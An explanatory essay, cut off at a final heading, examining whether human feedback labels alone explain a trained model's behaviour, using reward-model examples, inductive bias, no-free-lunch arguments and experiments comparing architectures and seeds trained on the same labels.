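# Can human feedback alone explain how a trained model behaves? The evidence from different models trained on the same labels

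## Human feedback and the claim that a model reflects it

Developers train many AI models on human feedback, meaning labels, ratings or choices between answers. A photo classifier learns from pictures that people have tagged. A chat assistant learns in part from raters who read two answers and mark the better one. It is natural to assume that such a model's behaviour reflects the people who gave the feedback, and that they are the source of any behaviour someone dislikes. One way to test this is to train two different models on the same feedback and compare how they behave.

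A small example comes from reward models, which score answers by how much people would like them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten of these models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every possible one-word reply. Of two models from the same developer, one scored "LOVE" highest, while the other scored "freedom" highest and "LOVE" fourth. The developer had trained both on the same preference data, according to a follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. However, the first was built from Google's language model Gemma and the second from Meta's Llama.

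Both models were trained on the same human choices, so those choices alone cannot explain why the models differ. This leaves open how much of a trained model's behaviour comes from the people who supplied the feedback and how much comes from everything else that went into it.

### From labels to an assistant

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training on labels corrects these weights repeatedly. The developer feeds in a photo that someone has tagged "cat", and the network computes a probability for each possible tag. A formula called the loss produces a single number that grows as the output gets further from the label. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next photo. After enough rounds, the network reproduces most of the labels. People have already tagged those photos,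 so the network is mainly useful for tagging new ones. Developers therefore keep some inputs out of training and test the finished model on these held-out inputs.

Much of what people want from an assistant is hard to label directly. A rater may not be able to score a poem out of ten and give it the same score a week later, but can usually say which of two poems is better. Developers therefore collect preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label showing which one a rater preferred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the label can also come from another AI system or an automatic checker, but this section is about labels from people. The reward model learns from many of these labels to score any single answer. It is typically a small network on top of an already trained language model, according to the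 survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from statistics, connects scores with choices. It gives each item a strength p above zero and sets the chance that a judge picks A over B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) rewrites each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number at all, and the formula becomes:

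P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The sigmoid of the difference is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that A wins 73 comparisons in 100. The loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the rater chose A, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if the rater chose B. In the second case, training makes a larger adjustment, which raises B's score relative to A's.

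Only differences between scores within a model affect its predictions, and adding ten to every score would change none of them. Comparing the 4.562 that "LOVE" scored in the Gemma-based model with the 3.359 that "freedom" scored in the Llama-based one is therefore meaningless. Within the Llama-based model, "freedom" scored 3.359 and "LOVE" scored 3.250. The formula converts that gap into a prediction that "freedom" would be chosen over "LOVE" only 53 times in 100, which makes the example less striking.

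The developer then uses the reward model to train an assistant. A language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This stage is reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. As Christian and colleagues set out in the follow-up, the ideal result with that penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(β·r), where r is the answer's reward score and β sets how strongly the reward affects the result.

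Take β = 1 and two answers to which the starting model gave probabilities of 10% and 20%. If the reward model scores the less likely answer one point higher, that answer goes from half as likely as its rival to about 1.36 times as likely. The starting model's habits still count in the result. An already trained language model can thus enter an assistant twice, once underneath the reward model and once as the thing that the reward adjusts. (Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the assistant on the pairs directly.)

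### What a label records

Here, a supervisor is the person or group whose feedback trains the model, and a rater is a supervisor who gives ratings or comparisons. People who say that a model reflects its supervisors may mean the supervisors' beliefs or their preferences, but the training program receives only labels.

The answer a rater believes is more accurate, the one they enjoy more, and the one they mark as better can differ. For example, a rater may believe that answer A is more accurate, enjoy answer B more because it is friendlier, and mark A because the written guidelines put accuracy first. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early assistant trained on human feedback, reports that its labelers' preferences depended, among other things, on the instructions they got, on the fact that this was a paid job, and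 on who was asking.

Raters' preferences also depend on what they believe the machine can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a long one well inland. A rater who expects flawless driving picks the cliff road, while one who expects the car to wobble picks the inland road. They give opposite labels even though both want the car to arrive safely and soon. If a car trained on the first rater's label later goes over the edge, the cause is the rater's mistaken belief about the car, not a desire for risk. The paper also reports a study with human participants, in which priming people about an agent's abilities changed their preferences by a statistically significant amount.

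### What else goes into a model

A network's *architecture* is the set of computations it performs and the way they connect, as chosen before training. A convolutional network, for instance, processes small patches of neighbouring pixels first and combines information over larger areas in later layers, while a vision transformer can relate distant patches of an image from its first layer.

The *base model* is the trained language model that a developer fine-tunes into a reward model or an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Gemma and Llama were the base models in the opening example. A fine-tuned model inherits both the base model's architecture and the effects of earlier training on its weights, so comparing two base models cannot isolate the effect of architecture.

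The *random seed* is the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Comparing two runs that differ only in their seed shows how much behaviour varies by chance.

*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning system prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data equally well. For example, someone who sees the numbers 1, 2, 4 may continue with 8, because each number is double the last, or with 7, because the steps grow by one. A learner with no inductive bias would have no basis for choosing an answer to a new input. A network's architecture, base model and training method all contribute to its inductive bias. The term does not mean unfair treatment of a group, as "bias" often does in everyday use, although inductive bias can lead to that.

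### The reflection claim at three strengths

The reflection claim is that a trained model's behaviour, including its errors, comes from its supervisors' beliefs and preferences. The claim has stronger and weaker versions, and evidence that refutes one can be consistent with another.

The strict form of the claim is that any competent model trained on the same labels will give the same answers, on new inputs as well as old ones. Two models that share their labels but disagree on a new input refute this, even if they differ only in their seed. The "LOVE" and "freedom" pair is such a case, provided the training data really were identical. A defender could weaken the claim by treating small disagreements as noise. To refute the weaker claim, two models would have to disagree by more than a change of seed produces.

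The error form applies only to mistakes. According to it, wherever a model is wrong, its supervisors were wrong first. Disagreement between two models does not settle whether this is true, because one may have copied a rater's mistake that the other happened to avoid. The error form would be refuted if a model got an input wrong that its supervisors, shown the same input, got right. Testing it therefore requires the supervisors' own answers on the new inputs and a right answer to compare them with. The opening example is not evidence against the error form, because nobody can mark "freedom" as an incorrect reply to a question about the greatest thing ever.

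The main-cause form of the claim is that labels matter most to how a model behaves, though other things matter too. To refute it, a researcher would have to show that changing the model while keeping the labels affects behaviour more than changing the labels while keeping the model. The result depends on how large each change is. Almost any model will behave differently if every label is reversed, but replacing one careful rater with another may change little. Any conclusion about the main cause therefore applies to a certain range of labels and models, and may not apply to others.

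### The dispute over bias as a data problem

The best-known public argument over a claim of this kind began in June 2020 with PULSE, a program that turns a pixelated face into a sharp one. Given a pixelated picture of Barack Obama, it produced a white man. Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said the network had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the replies. Timnit Gebru, who studies fairness in AI, objected that dataset bias does not account for all the harms. Charles Isbell, another AI researcher, pointed out that learning algorithms have inductive biases that go beyond anything in the data.

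LeCun answered that he had never written "only", and he listed architecture and the training objective among the possible causes. He still held that data was the main cause, describing "data as the primary source of bias" in modern systems. His argument was about training data in general, of which labels are one part. His Senegal example supports only half of this claim, because it imagines changing the data while the system stays fixed but doesn't consider changing the system while the data stays fixed. For the second case, he simply asserted that the choice between standard network types working from pixels would not bias a system towards certain kinds of people. He did grant that anyone who builds on someone else's pretrained model takes over that model's biases, which applies to a developer who builds a reward model on Gemma or Llama.

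Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, later tested whether gender bias in face recognition depends on a model's architecture. They trained 29 architectures in 355 runs on face datasets balanced between men and women, which is close to the remedy LeCun had recommended. For each test photo, they counted how many photos of other people the system placed closer to it than a photo of the same person, then compared the average counts for men and women. The gap varied between architectures, and accuracy was a poor guide to its size. Among the reasonably accurate models, the correlation between overall error and the gender gap was 0.11 on one dataset and 0.29 on the other.

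This counts against LeCun's claim about network types, with some reservations. The runs also varied the optimizer, learning rate and loss function, and a few architectures gave very different results from seed to seed when the team retrained them. Equal numbers of men and women also don't guarantee that the photos are equally good. Since the balance stayed the same throughout, the experiment can't show whether architecture matters more or less than lopsided data would, so it doesn't rule out the version of the claim in which data is the main cause.

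Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, thinks the stronger versions of this claim are still common. In *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021), she calls it a "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model "merely reflects existing algorithmic bias in the dataset". Her counterexamples include two design choices: how long to train the model and whether to use differential privacy, a technique that protects individual records. Both can change how accurate a model is for groups with few examples in the data.

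With chat assistants, the argument moved from datasets to raters. New Atlas quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI: "The bias I'm most nervous about is the bias of the human feedback raters." This comes close to saying that human feedback is the main cause of a model's behaviour, but does not quite say so. The researchers who developed the methods tended to be more careful. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assumed that a model could learn a user's intentions accurately enough, but only with the right data and if "the reward model generalizes correctly". Labels alone cannot meet the second condition. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* likewise describes an assistant's behaviour as a product of the underlying model, the fine-tuning data and the training method.

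Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, came much closer to the strict form of the claim in a November 2024 post that Willison (2024) copied to his blog. Karpathy wrote that people who "ask an AI" should think of it as "asking the average data labeler". This is sound advice against mysticism, but as a theory it has trouble with questions that no labeler ever answered. The system answers those with responses that are statistically similar to its training material, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what "Ask the AI" really means*. But a question about the sights of Utrecht resembles both one about the sights of Amsterdam and one about the history of Utrecht, and the labelers never said which resemblance should count.

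## Why labels leave behaviour on new inputs open

The difficulty with the Utrecht question also arises outside language and chat assistants, even in a case with few enough possibilities to count.

Suppose a spam filter looks at four yes/no features of a message: whether the sender is known, whether there is a link, whether there is an attachment, and whether the subject line is in capitals. That makes 2^4 = 16 possible inputs. A rule assigns "spam" or "not spam" to each input, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible rules. If a supervisor labels ten of the inputs, the other six can still take either answer, so 2^6 = 64 rules fit every label.

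The surviving rules split evenly on each of the six unlabelled inputs, with 32 classifying it as spam and 32 as not spam, so a majority vote can't decide any of them. Labelling one more input would cut the number of rules to 32, but those would still split evenly on each of the other five. Only labelling all sixteen inputs would narrow the rules to one, and the filter would then have no unlabelled inputs to predict.

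Real datasets cover a much smaller share of the possible inputs. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small labelled photos, stores each photo as 3,072 colour values. The number of possible images of that size has about 7,400 digits.

### Learning needs a bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell concluded in 1980 that a program cannot classify new inputs if its only basis for choosing a rule is consistency with its labelled examples. It can only repeat the labels it was given. To classify anything new, it needs an inductive bias, which is some other basis for preferring one consistent rule over another.

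A developer can exclude some rules in advance. Suppose the filter may only use the ten rules that depend on a single feature or give the same answer to every input. Any two of these rules agree on at most eight of the sixteen inputs, so at most one can fit all ten labels. If one does, it determines the filter's answers for all six new messages, but those answers depend on the exclusion as much as on the labels. A filter restricted to another family of rules could fit the same ten labels and give different answers.

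Neural networks rule out far fewer ways of labelling the data. In a well-known 2017 experiment, described in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of a standard image dataset with random ones. Popular networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, although these labels had no relation to the images. When trained on the original labels, the same networks also classified new photos well.

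A network that can fit random labels could presumably also fit a training set that combines the original, correctly labelled photos with the test photos under wrong labels. If so, some setting of its weights matches every correct training label and still gets the test photos wrong. Training on the correct labels alone does not normally lead to such a setting. Since the labels do not rule it out, something else must affect which setting training reaches.

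### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Each of the 64 surviving spam rules gets all six new inputs right under one of the 64 possible sets of correct labels, five right under six, four under fifteen, three under twenty, two under fifteen, one under six, and none under one. Each rule therefore averages three right out of six. David Wolpert, a mathematician and physicist, gave this counting argument its best-known form in the 1990s. He proved that if every possible set of correct labels counts equally, all learning algorithms have the same expected error on inputs outside the training set.

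Wolpert denied at the time that this means no learning method is better than any other, though people often read it that way. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, quote his disclaimer that he was making no claim about algorithms "in practice, in the real world". They explain that the equal weighting amounts to assuming that past examples carry no information about new ones, which is why all methods do equally badly under it. They see no reason to accept that assumption. Without it, they keep the weaker result that for every algorithm that goes from data alone to a conclusion, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well.

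Wolpert gives a fair answer to part of this objection in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). He says that he uses the equal weighting of problems as a tool and does not advocate it, and that merely saying the real world is less uniform does not tell anyone which algorithm to use. He describes a scientist who tests several methods on data kept out of training and then picks the one that did worst. Nobody would do this, but proving that it is a bad idea requires an assumption about which problems the world contains.

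Even the weaker result is a problem for the reflection claim, because ten labels without a bias don't determine the answer to an eleventh input. But the mathematics does not show that two real models will disagree. They might share a bias that leads them to the same answer wherever the labels allow more than one.

### The same labels, opposite answers

Even in a simple case, two models trained on the same labels can behave differently on new inputs. Suppose every object is either red or blue, and either round or square. A supervisor labels a red round object + and a blue square one −. The program receives each object as two numbers, one for colour (2 for red, −2 for blue) and one for shape (1 for round, −1 for square). The training points are therefore (2, 1), labelled +, and (−2, −1), labelled −.

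A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs + if the total is above zero and − if it is below. Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves them in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For the + example, that direction is (2, 1). For the − example, (−2, −1), lowering the loss means lowering the score, so the direction is the point with its signs flipped, which is also (2, 1). Every step adds a positive multiple of (2, 1), so the weights stay proportional to (2, 1) however long training lasts.

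For a blue round object, (−2, 1), the classifier with weights of exactly (2, 1) gives a score of 2 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −3, so its answer is −.

A second developer records the same objects with colour at scale 1 and shape at scale 2. The training points become (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and by the same reasoning the weights become proportional to (1, 2). The blue round object is now (−1, 2), which scores 1 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = +3, so the answer is +.

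The supervisor, objects, labels and training method are the same in both cases, but one classifier relies mainly on colour and the other mainly on shape, because in each case that feature was recorded with larger numbers. Putting both features on the same scale does not settle how to classify the blue round object. The weights become proportional to (1, 1), so the object scores 0, which is a tie like the one in the spam filter example.

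If the supervisor had shape in mind, the first classifier makes a mistake that can't be detected from the labels. A third label, on a blue round object, would have prevented it for this kind of classifier. Knowing which label to ask for is harder when the inputs are photos or conversations and nobody has a list of the features.

### What preference pairs leave open

Comparisons have a gap of their own, which more data of the same kind will not close. An amount added to every score drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula, and it can be a different amount for each prompt. Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x, and let c(x) be any number that depends on the prompt alone. Adding c(x) to every score gives:

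[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Every predicted preference and the loss stay the same. With unlimited comparisons, a developer could work out each difference exactly and still know nothing about c(x).

Suppose one reward model scores two answers to a recipe request at 2 and 1, and two answers to a legal question at 5 and 4. A second model scores the recipe answers at 7 and 6 and the legal answers at 5 and 4. Both models predict that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer to each prompt 73% of the time. But a developer who discards every answer scoring below 3 would lose both recipe answers with the first model and none with the second.

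This particular gap is mostly harmless when the developer uses the scores to train an assistant. In the ideal result of RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, adding c(x) to the scores multiplies the probability of every answer to the prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

A gap in the comparisons within a single prompt matters more. Suppose raters compare short answers with short ones and long answers with long ones, but never a short answer with a long one. Adding five to the score of every long answer would not change the predictions for any pair the raters saw, but it would make the assistant write long answers. The raters expressed no preference about length, so any preference the assistant has must come from somewhere else. Real preference data are rarely divided this neatly, but raters compare some kinds of answer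 much more often than others. The less often they compare two kinds, the more the difference between their scores depends on the model.

### Language models that pass the same test

Testing on held-out inputs can catch such differences only on the kinds of input the test includes. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that two language models can do equally well on unlimited test text and still behave very differently.

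Their argument depends on how researchers measure the fit between a language model and its text. The usual measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities the model gives to pieces of text with how often those pieces occur. It weights each piece by how often it occurs, so text that never occurs has a weight of zero. Two models can therefore both have a divergence of zero and still give opposite completions to a prompt that never occurs.

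Researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on strings such as "aabb" and "aaabbb", in which the numbers of a's and b's match and no a comes after a b. They then gave the model openings such as "abaa", which already break the second rule. Averaged over 20 random seeds, the model still completed 43.7% of them with matching numbers of a's and b's, while an untrained model never did. Every training string followed both rules, so the training text did not determine whether the model should keep following the first rule once the second was broken.

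The researchers also trained two other models with extra examples, which taught one to keep the matching rule on such openings and the other to break it. Both reached the same test loss as the original, but their success rates on the broken strings were far apart. The extra examples caused that difference, so the result is evidence that the test cannot detect such differences, but not that changing the architecture or seed would produce them. The 43.7% is more relevant here because the researchers attribute it to the network's inductive bias alone.

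Few real prompts are strictly impossible, so Reizinger and colleagues add a proof for rare ones. It concerns in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They start from an idealised model that has this ability and change its answers on a few long prompts, so that the changed model lacks the ability on those prompts. Longer prompts are rarer, so making the prompts long enough can make the divergence between the two models arbitrarily small. However, they constructed the second model deliberately and did not show that ordinary training would produce it.

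### The reply that networks favour simple functions

The main objection is that counting rules treats them as equally likely, when training favours some over others. Of the 64 spam rules that fit the labels, one might be "spam if the sender is unknown" while another needs a separate clause for every message. If a network is much more likely to learn the first, it hardly matters that the second also fits the labels.

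There is good evidence for such a preference. Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who found that a function's chance of arising from random weights varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially as its description gets longer. If each extra bit of description halved the chance, a function with a description ten bits shorter than another's would be 1,024 times as likely.

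Training also seems to favour simple functions. According to a summary in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a linear classifier can account well for a network's predictions early in training, and the network learns more complex functions later.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) use this to answer Wolpert. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Almost all the datasets in Wolpert's average are patternless, so no short program produces them, whereas real datasets compress well. They found that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, strongly favoured number sequences with short descriptions, and that language models with random weights already leaned the same way. Vision networks also generalised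 well when trained on tables of airline delays and advertising clicks rearranged into images, although the tables had nothing in common with photographs.

This is a better explanation of why learning works at all than any counting argument. But the evidence is mostly about distinguishing patterns from noise. Colour and shape are both patterns, so a general preference for simplicity may not determine which one a model learns.

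Zack Davis, a blogger, and Duncan Sabien, a writer, argued over the same objection in 2025. Sabien had explained the danger of advanced AI with a drawing of two shapes, one for the training data and one for the resulting system, and had written that many different shapes would pass the same test. Davis called this a naive counting argument. He wrote that if training finds roughly the simplest function that fits, one has to explain why that function would be a bad one. He was objecting only to the argument, not claiming that AI was safe. Sabien accepted that the preference for simple functions was real and gave some cause for hope, but thought a mere tendency too weak to remove the problem. He placed the burden of proof on anyone who claimed to know how to choose the right data.

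Davis is right that a bare count proves little about which model training will produce, but his correction helps the reflection claim less than it might seem to. If every network learns the simplest rule that fits its labels, models trained on the same labels will agree, and the strict form of the claim will pass its test. But the supervisors only label some examples, and the networks' shared bias towards simple rules determines which of the rules fitting those labels the models learn.

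### Simple in which encoding?

It is also doubtful that there is one simplest rule for all networks to find. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the simplicity of a single rule depends on the language used to describe it, since changing the encoding can lengthen or shorten its description.

Suppose the classifier of coloured objects has to output exactly +1 for the red round object and −1 for the blue square one, which makes the task linear regression. Gradient descent from zero then provably ends at the weights that fit the labels with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). Researchers often treat a small norm as a form of simplicity. With colour at scale 2, those weights are 0.4 for colour and 0.2 for shape, with a norm of about 0.45. The rule that goes mainly by shape also fits the labels, but its weights in this encoding are 0.1 for colour and 0.8 for shape,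 with a norm of about 0.81. With shape at scale 2 instead, the two norms swap, so which rule is simpler by this measure depends on the encoding.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Switching to another programming language changes that length by no more than a fixed amount, however large the dataset. This amount is negligible when telling a large, regular dataset from noise, but it can easily exceed the difference in length between a rule about colour and a rule about shape. The choice of language can therefore decide which rule counts as simpler.

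The later layers of two image classifiers can receive different numbers for the same image, because the outputs of earlier layers depend on the architecture and any previous training. This is true even though developers don't choose encodings at random and nearly all image classifiers receive the same pixel values. Reward models are especially similar to the coloured-objects example because their final scoring layer is often linear and takes its inputs from a base model. If a feature has larger values in one base model than in another, the scoring layer on the first would initially learn to use it faster. Fine-tuning usually adjusts the base model too, so the initial scales don't necessarily determine the outcome.

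The theory also has a gap. Classical results connect good performance on new inputs to the simplicity of the whole set of rules a program can learn, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of the single rule it ends up with. Goldblum and colleagues use bounds that apply to single models, but Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that such bounds are tight only if the rules that fit the data are also short under a measure fixed beforehand. This assumption about the task may well be a good one for photos or English text, but it doesn't follow from the labels or the mathematics.

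### A simple rule and the supervisor's rule

Even if two networks agree on what is simple, their supervisor may have meant something else. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on images of coloured, textured shapes in which two features, such as colour and shape, always went together, so either was enough to predict every label. They then tested how accurately a simple classifier could identify each feature from the network's inner layers.

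In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, colour was almost perfectly readable after training. Shape was much less readable, and in some layers it was harder to read than before training. When shape and texture were correlated, shape was more readable than texture. ResNet-50, a later and deeper network, showed the same order of colour, shape, then texture. The features were also readable in this order in both networks before any training on labels.

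The experiment used artificial images and measured what the networks' layers contain, which is not quite the same as what decides their answers. Still, the result shows how a supervisor who sorted such objects by shape could get a network that had mostly learned about colour. Comparing AlexNet with ResNet-50 might not expose the problem, because both lean towards colour. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that either has learned what the supervisor meant.

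More data does not always correct this preference. In a second set of experiments, Hermann and Lampinen gave networks one feature that was easy to extract and another that was harder to extract but predicted the labels more reliably. In some cases the easy feature suppressed the harder one. So a supervisor's labels can contain evidence for the right rule that the network hardly uses.

People also favour some rules over others, and the rules they favour can differ from those a network learns. For instance, many image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape. This is one reason Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed learning a human prior, so that people's sense of what is plausible would help to choose between rules that fit the labels equally well.

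## How architectures are compared on a shared labelled subset

Nobody can list the rules that a large network tends to learn, but their effects appear on inputs whose answers the labels don't determine. The usual experiment is to train two architectures on the same labels and compare their outputs on new inputs.

### The experiment

Suppose a company wants a model that identifies complaints among customer messages, and a researcher there wants to know how much the model's answers depend on its architecture. She sets aside 5,000 messages for testing, draws 10,000 of the rest at random, and asks supervisors to label both sets. The 10,000 labelled messages are the shared labelled subset, which stays the same for every model. She trains architecture A on this subset five times, with a different random seed each time, and does the same with architecture B. Then she records how each of the ten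 models classifies the test messages.

If the A models classify a message as a complaint and the B models don't, something other than the labels must cause the difference, because both were trained on the same labels. The labels may still explain everything A and B agree on, and another thousand labels might have made them agree on this message too.

In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained a base network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. They then trained other networks that mostly differed from it in one respect at a time, such as the starting weights, the order of the photos, the learning rate or the architecture. In one condition, the only difference was the small random variation that graphics processors introduce into calculations. Changing the architecture altered the pattern of errors on these photos no more than this variation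 did.

### Error consistency

Two models with 90% accuracy agree on most inputs even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement says little. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a measure called error consistency. It adapts Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters, and counts two models as agreeing on an input when both are right or both are wrong:

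κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would both be right or both be wrong, given their accuracies, if their errors were independent. If each is 90% accurate, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of inputs and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the expected agreement is 0.82. If they actually agree on 0.90 of inputs, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they err on exactly the same inputs.

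In a test of 1,000 inputs, each of these models makes 100 errors, and they share 50. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to share ten. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) also interpret κ, for two equally accurate models, as the proportion of responses that one model would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement if it answered the rest independently. In this example, that proportion is 44%.

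Estimates of κ from small test sets are unreliable. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs. They recommend estimating the interval by resampling the test inputs many times and recalculating κ each time. This interval accounts for chance in which inputs were chosen but not for randomness in training.

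The formula also treats all inputs as equally hard. Suppose that, out of 1,000 inputs, every model gets the same 600 easy ones right and the same 100 nearly impossible ones wrong. On the other 300, each model is right half the time, independently of the other models. Accuracy is then 75% and expected agreement is 0.625, but observed agreement is 0.85, so κ is 0.6. This makes the models look similar, even though they agree only by chance on the 300 inputs where they can differ.

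When Meding and colleagues removed the ImageNet photos that all their networks got right or all got wrong, κ for many pairs fell close to zero. Part of that fall may come from the selection, since removing unanimous cases lowers the measured agreement among the same networks. Using a separate set of models to pick the photos of middling difficulty would avoid this problem.

### Disagreement between seeds

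Two runs of one architecture also disagree. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) measured how much. They pretrained the language model BERT in five sizes and fine-tuned all of them on the same labelled sentence pairs, where the task was to judge how the meaning of one sentence bears on the other. In a simple comparison of the two largest sizes, LARGE was right and BASE wrong on 7% of test inputs, and the reverse was true on 4.5%, so the two models differed on 11.5%. But two BASE models with different pretraining seeds differed on 10.6%, and two LARGE models on 10.1%.

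There is an exact way to subtract this. For one input, let a be the share of A's runs that get it right and b the share of B's runs. Write D(A, B) for the chance that a random run of A and a random run of B differ in whether they are right, and D(A, A) for the same chance with two runs of A. Then:

D(A, B) − ½ [D(A, A) + D(B, B)] = (a − b)²

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.5, a run of A and a run of B differ half the time. Two runs of A differ 18% of the time and two runs of B differ 50% of the time, for an average of 34%. The architecture accounts for the remaining 16%, which equals (0.9 − 0.5)². Averaged over all inputs, the same subtraction leaves only about one of the 11.5 points for BASE and LARGE, so most of the apparent effect of size would also have appeared between reruns of the same model.

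Two architectures can differ reliably on some inputs even when their average difference is small. To count these inputs, Zhong and colleagues pretrained each model size with ten seeds and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times. They also split the models into two mixed groups, each with half of the smaller and half of the larger models, so that any difference between the groups would be due to chance. LARGE was less accurate than MINI, the smallest size, by at least 40 percentage points on 4.2% of inputs. Between the mixed groups, a gap that large appeared on only about 0.35%. So LARGE is worse than MINI on at least roughly 4% of inputs, even though its overall accuracy is ten percentage points higher.

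### Dividing the variance

To compare the effect of architecture with that of the labels, a researcher has to vary both. Suppose two groups of raters label the same 10,000 messages, and she trains each architecture on each group's labels with many seeds. For one held-out message, the share of runs that call it a complaint might be:

| | Labels from group 1 | Labels from group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
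| Architecture A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Architecture B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Of all runs, 60% label the message "complaint", so the variance of the answer is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The averages for the two architectures each lie 0.2 from the overall average, which contributes 0.2² = 0.04. The averages for the two rater groups each lie 0.1 from it, which contributes 0.01. The other 0.19 is variation between seeds. On this message, architecture accounts for four times as much variance as the choice of rater group, and seeds account for more than both. If changing the labels had moved A's answers but not B's, the variance would also include an interaction, a part that neither architecture nor rater group explains alone.

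Averaging the results of this calculation over all held-out messages directly tests the main-cause form of the reflection claim for these rater groups and architectures.

The test needs many runs because, with five seeds per cell, a true share of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.22. The cells would differ by chance, and some seed variance would be mistaken for an effect of architecture. Zhong and colleagues, who did not vary the labels, corrected for a similar distortion when they divided BERT's errors by source. Of the BASE model's 18.7% error rate, they attributed 4.3 points to the fine-tuning seed, 1.0 to the pretraining seed, and the remaining 13.4 to errors that persist when the runs are averaged.

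The comparison also depends on which examples happen to be drawn for the subset. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that data sampling, starting weights and the choice of training settings all markedly affect comparisons between learning methods. Careful researchers therefore repeat the whole procedure on several random subsets, using the same subset for both architectures each time.

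### What a curve over subset sizes adds

Using a single subset size shows only how much the models disagree after training on that number of labels. Repeating the experiment with, say, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 labels shows whether the disagreement shrinks as labels are added. If the disagreement beyond the seed baseline falls towards zero, the architecture was influencing behaviour that more labels can determine. If it levels off, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to help, as when raters never compare a short answer with a long one. Each larger subset should contain the smaller ones, so that differences between sizes don't partly reflect which messages happened to be drawn. Researchers should also account for the number of training steps, because the same number of passes through a smaller subset means fewer adjustments to the weights.

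Curves of error against training-set size also need several seeds. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports training a competition entry on nested subsets of 2,000 to 3,000 items. With the original seed, the error measure on 1,000 test items fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the subsets grew, which looked like steady improvement. With three new seeds, the average stayed at about 0.04 at every size. Models trained with the new seeds all repeated 18 of the submitted model's 35 errors at every size the team compared, but changing the seed could correct the other 17.

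### What else differs between two models

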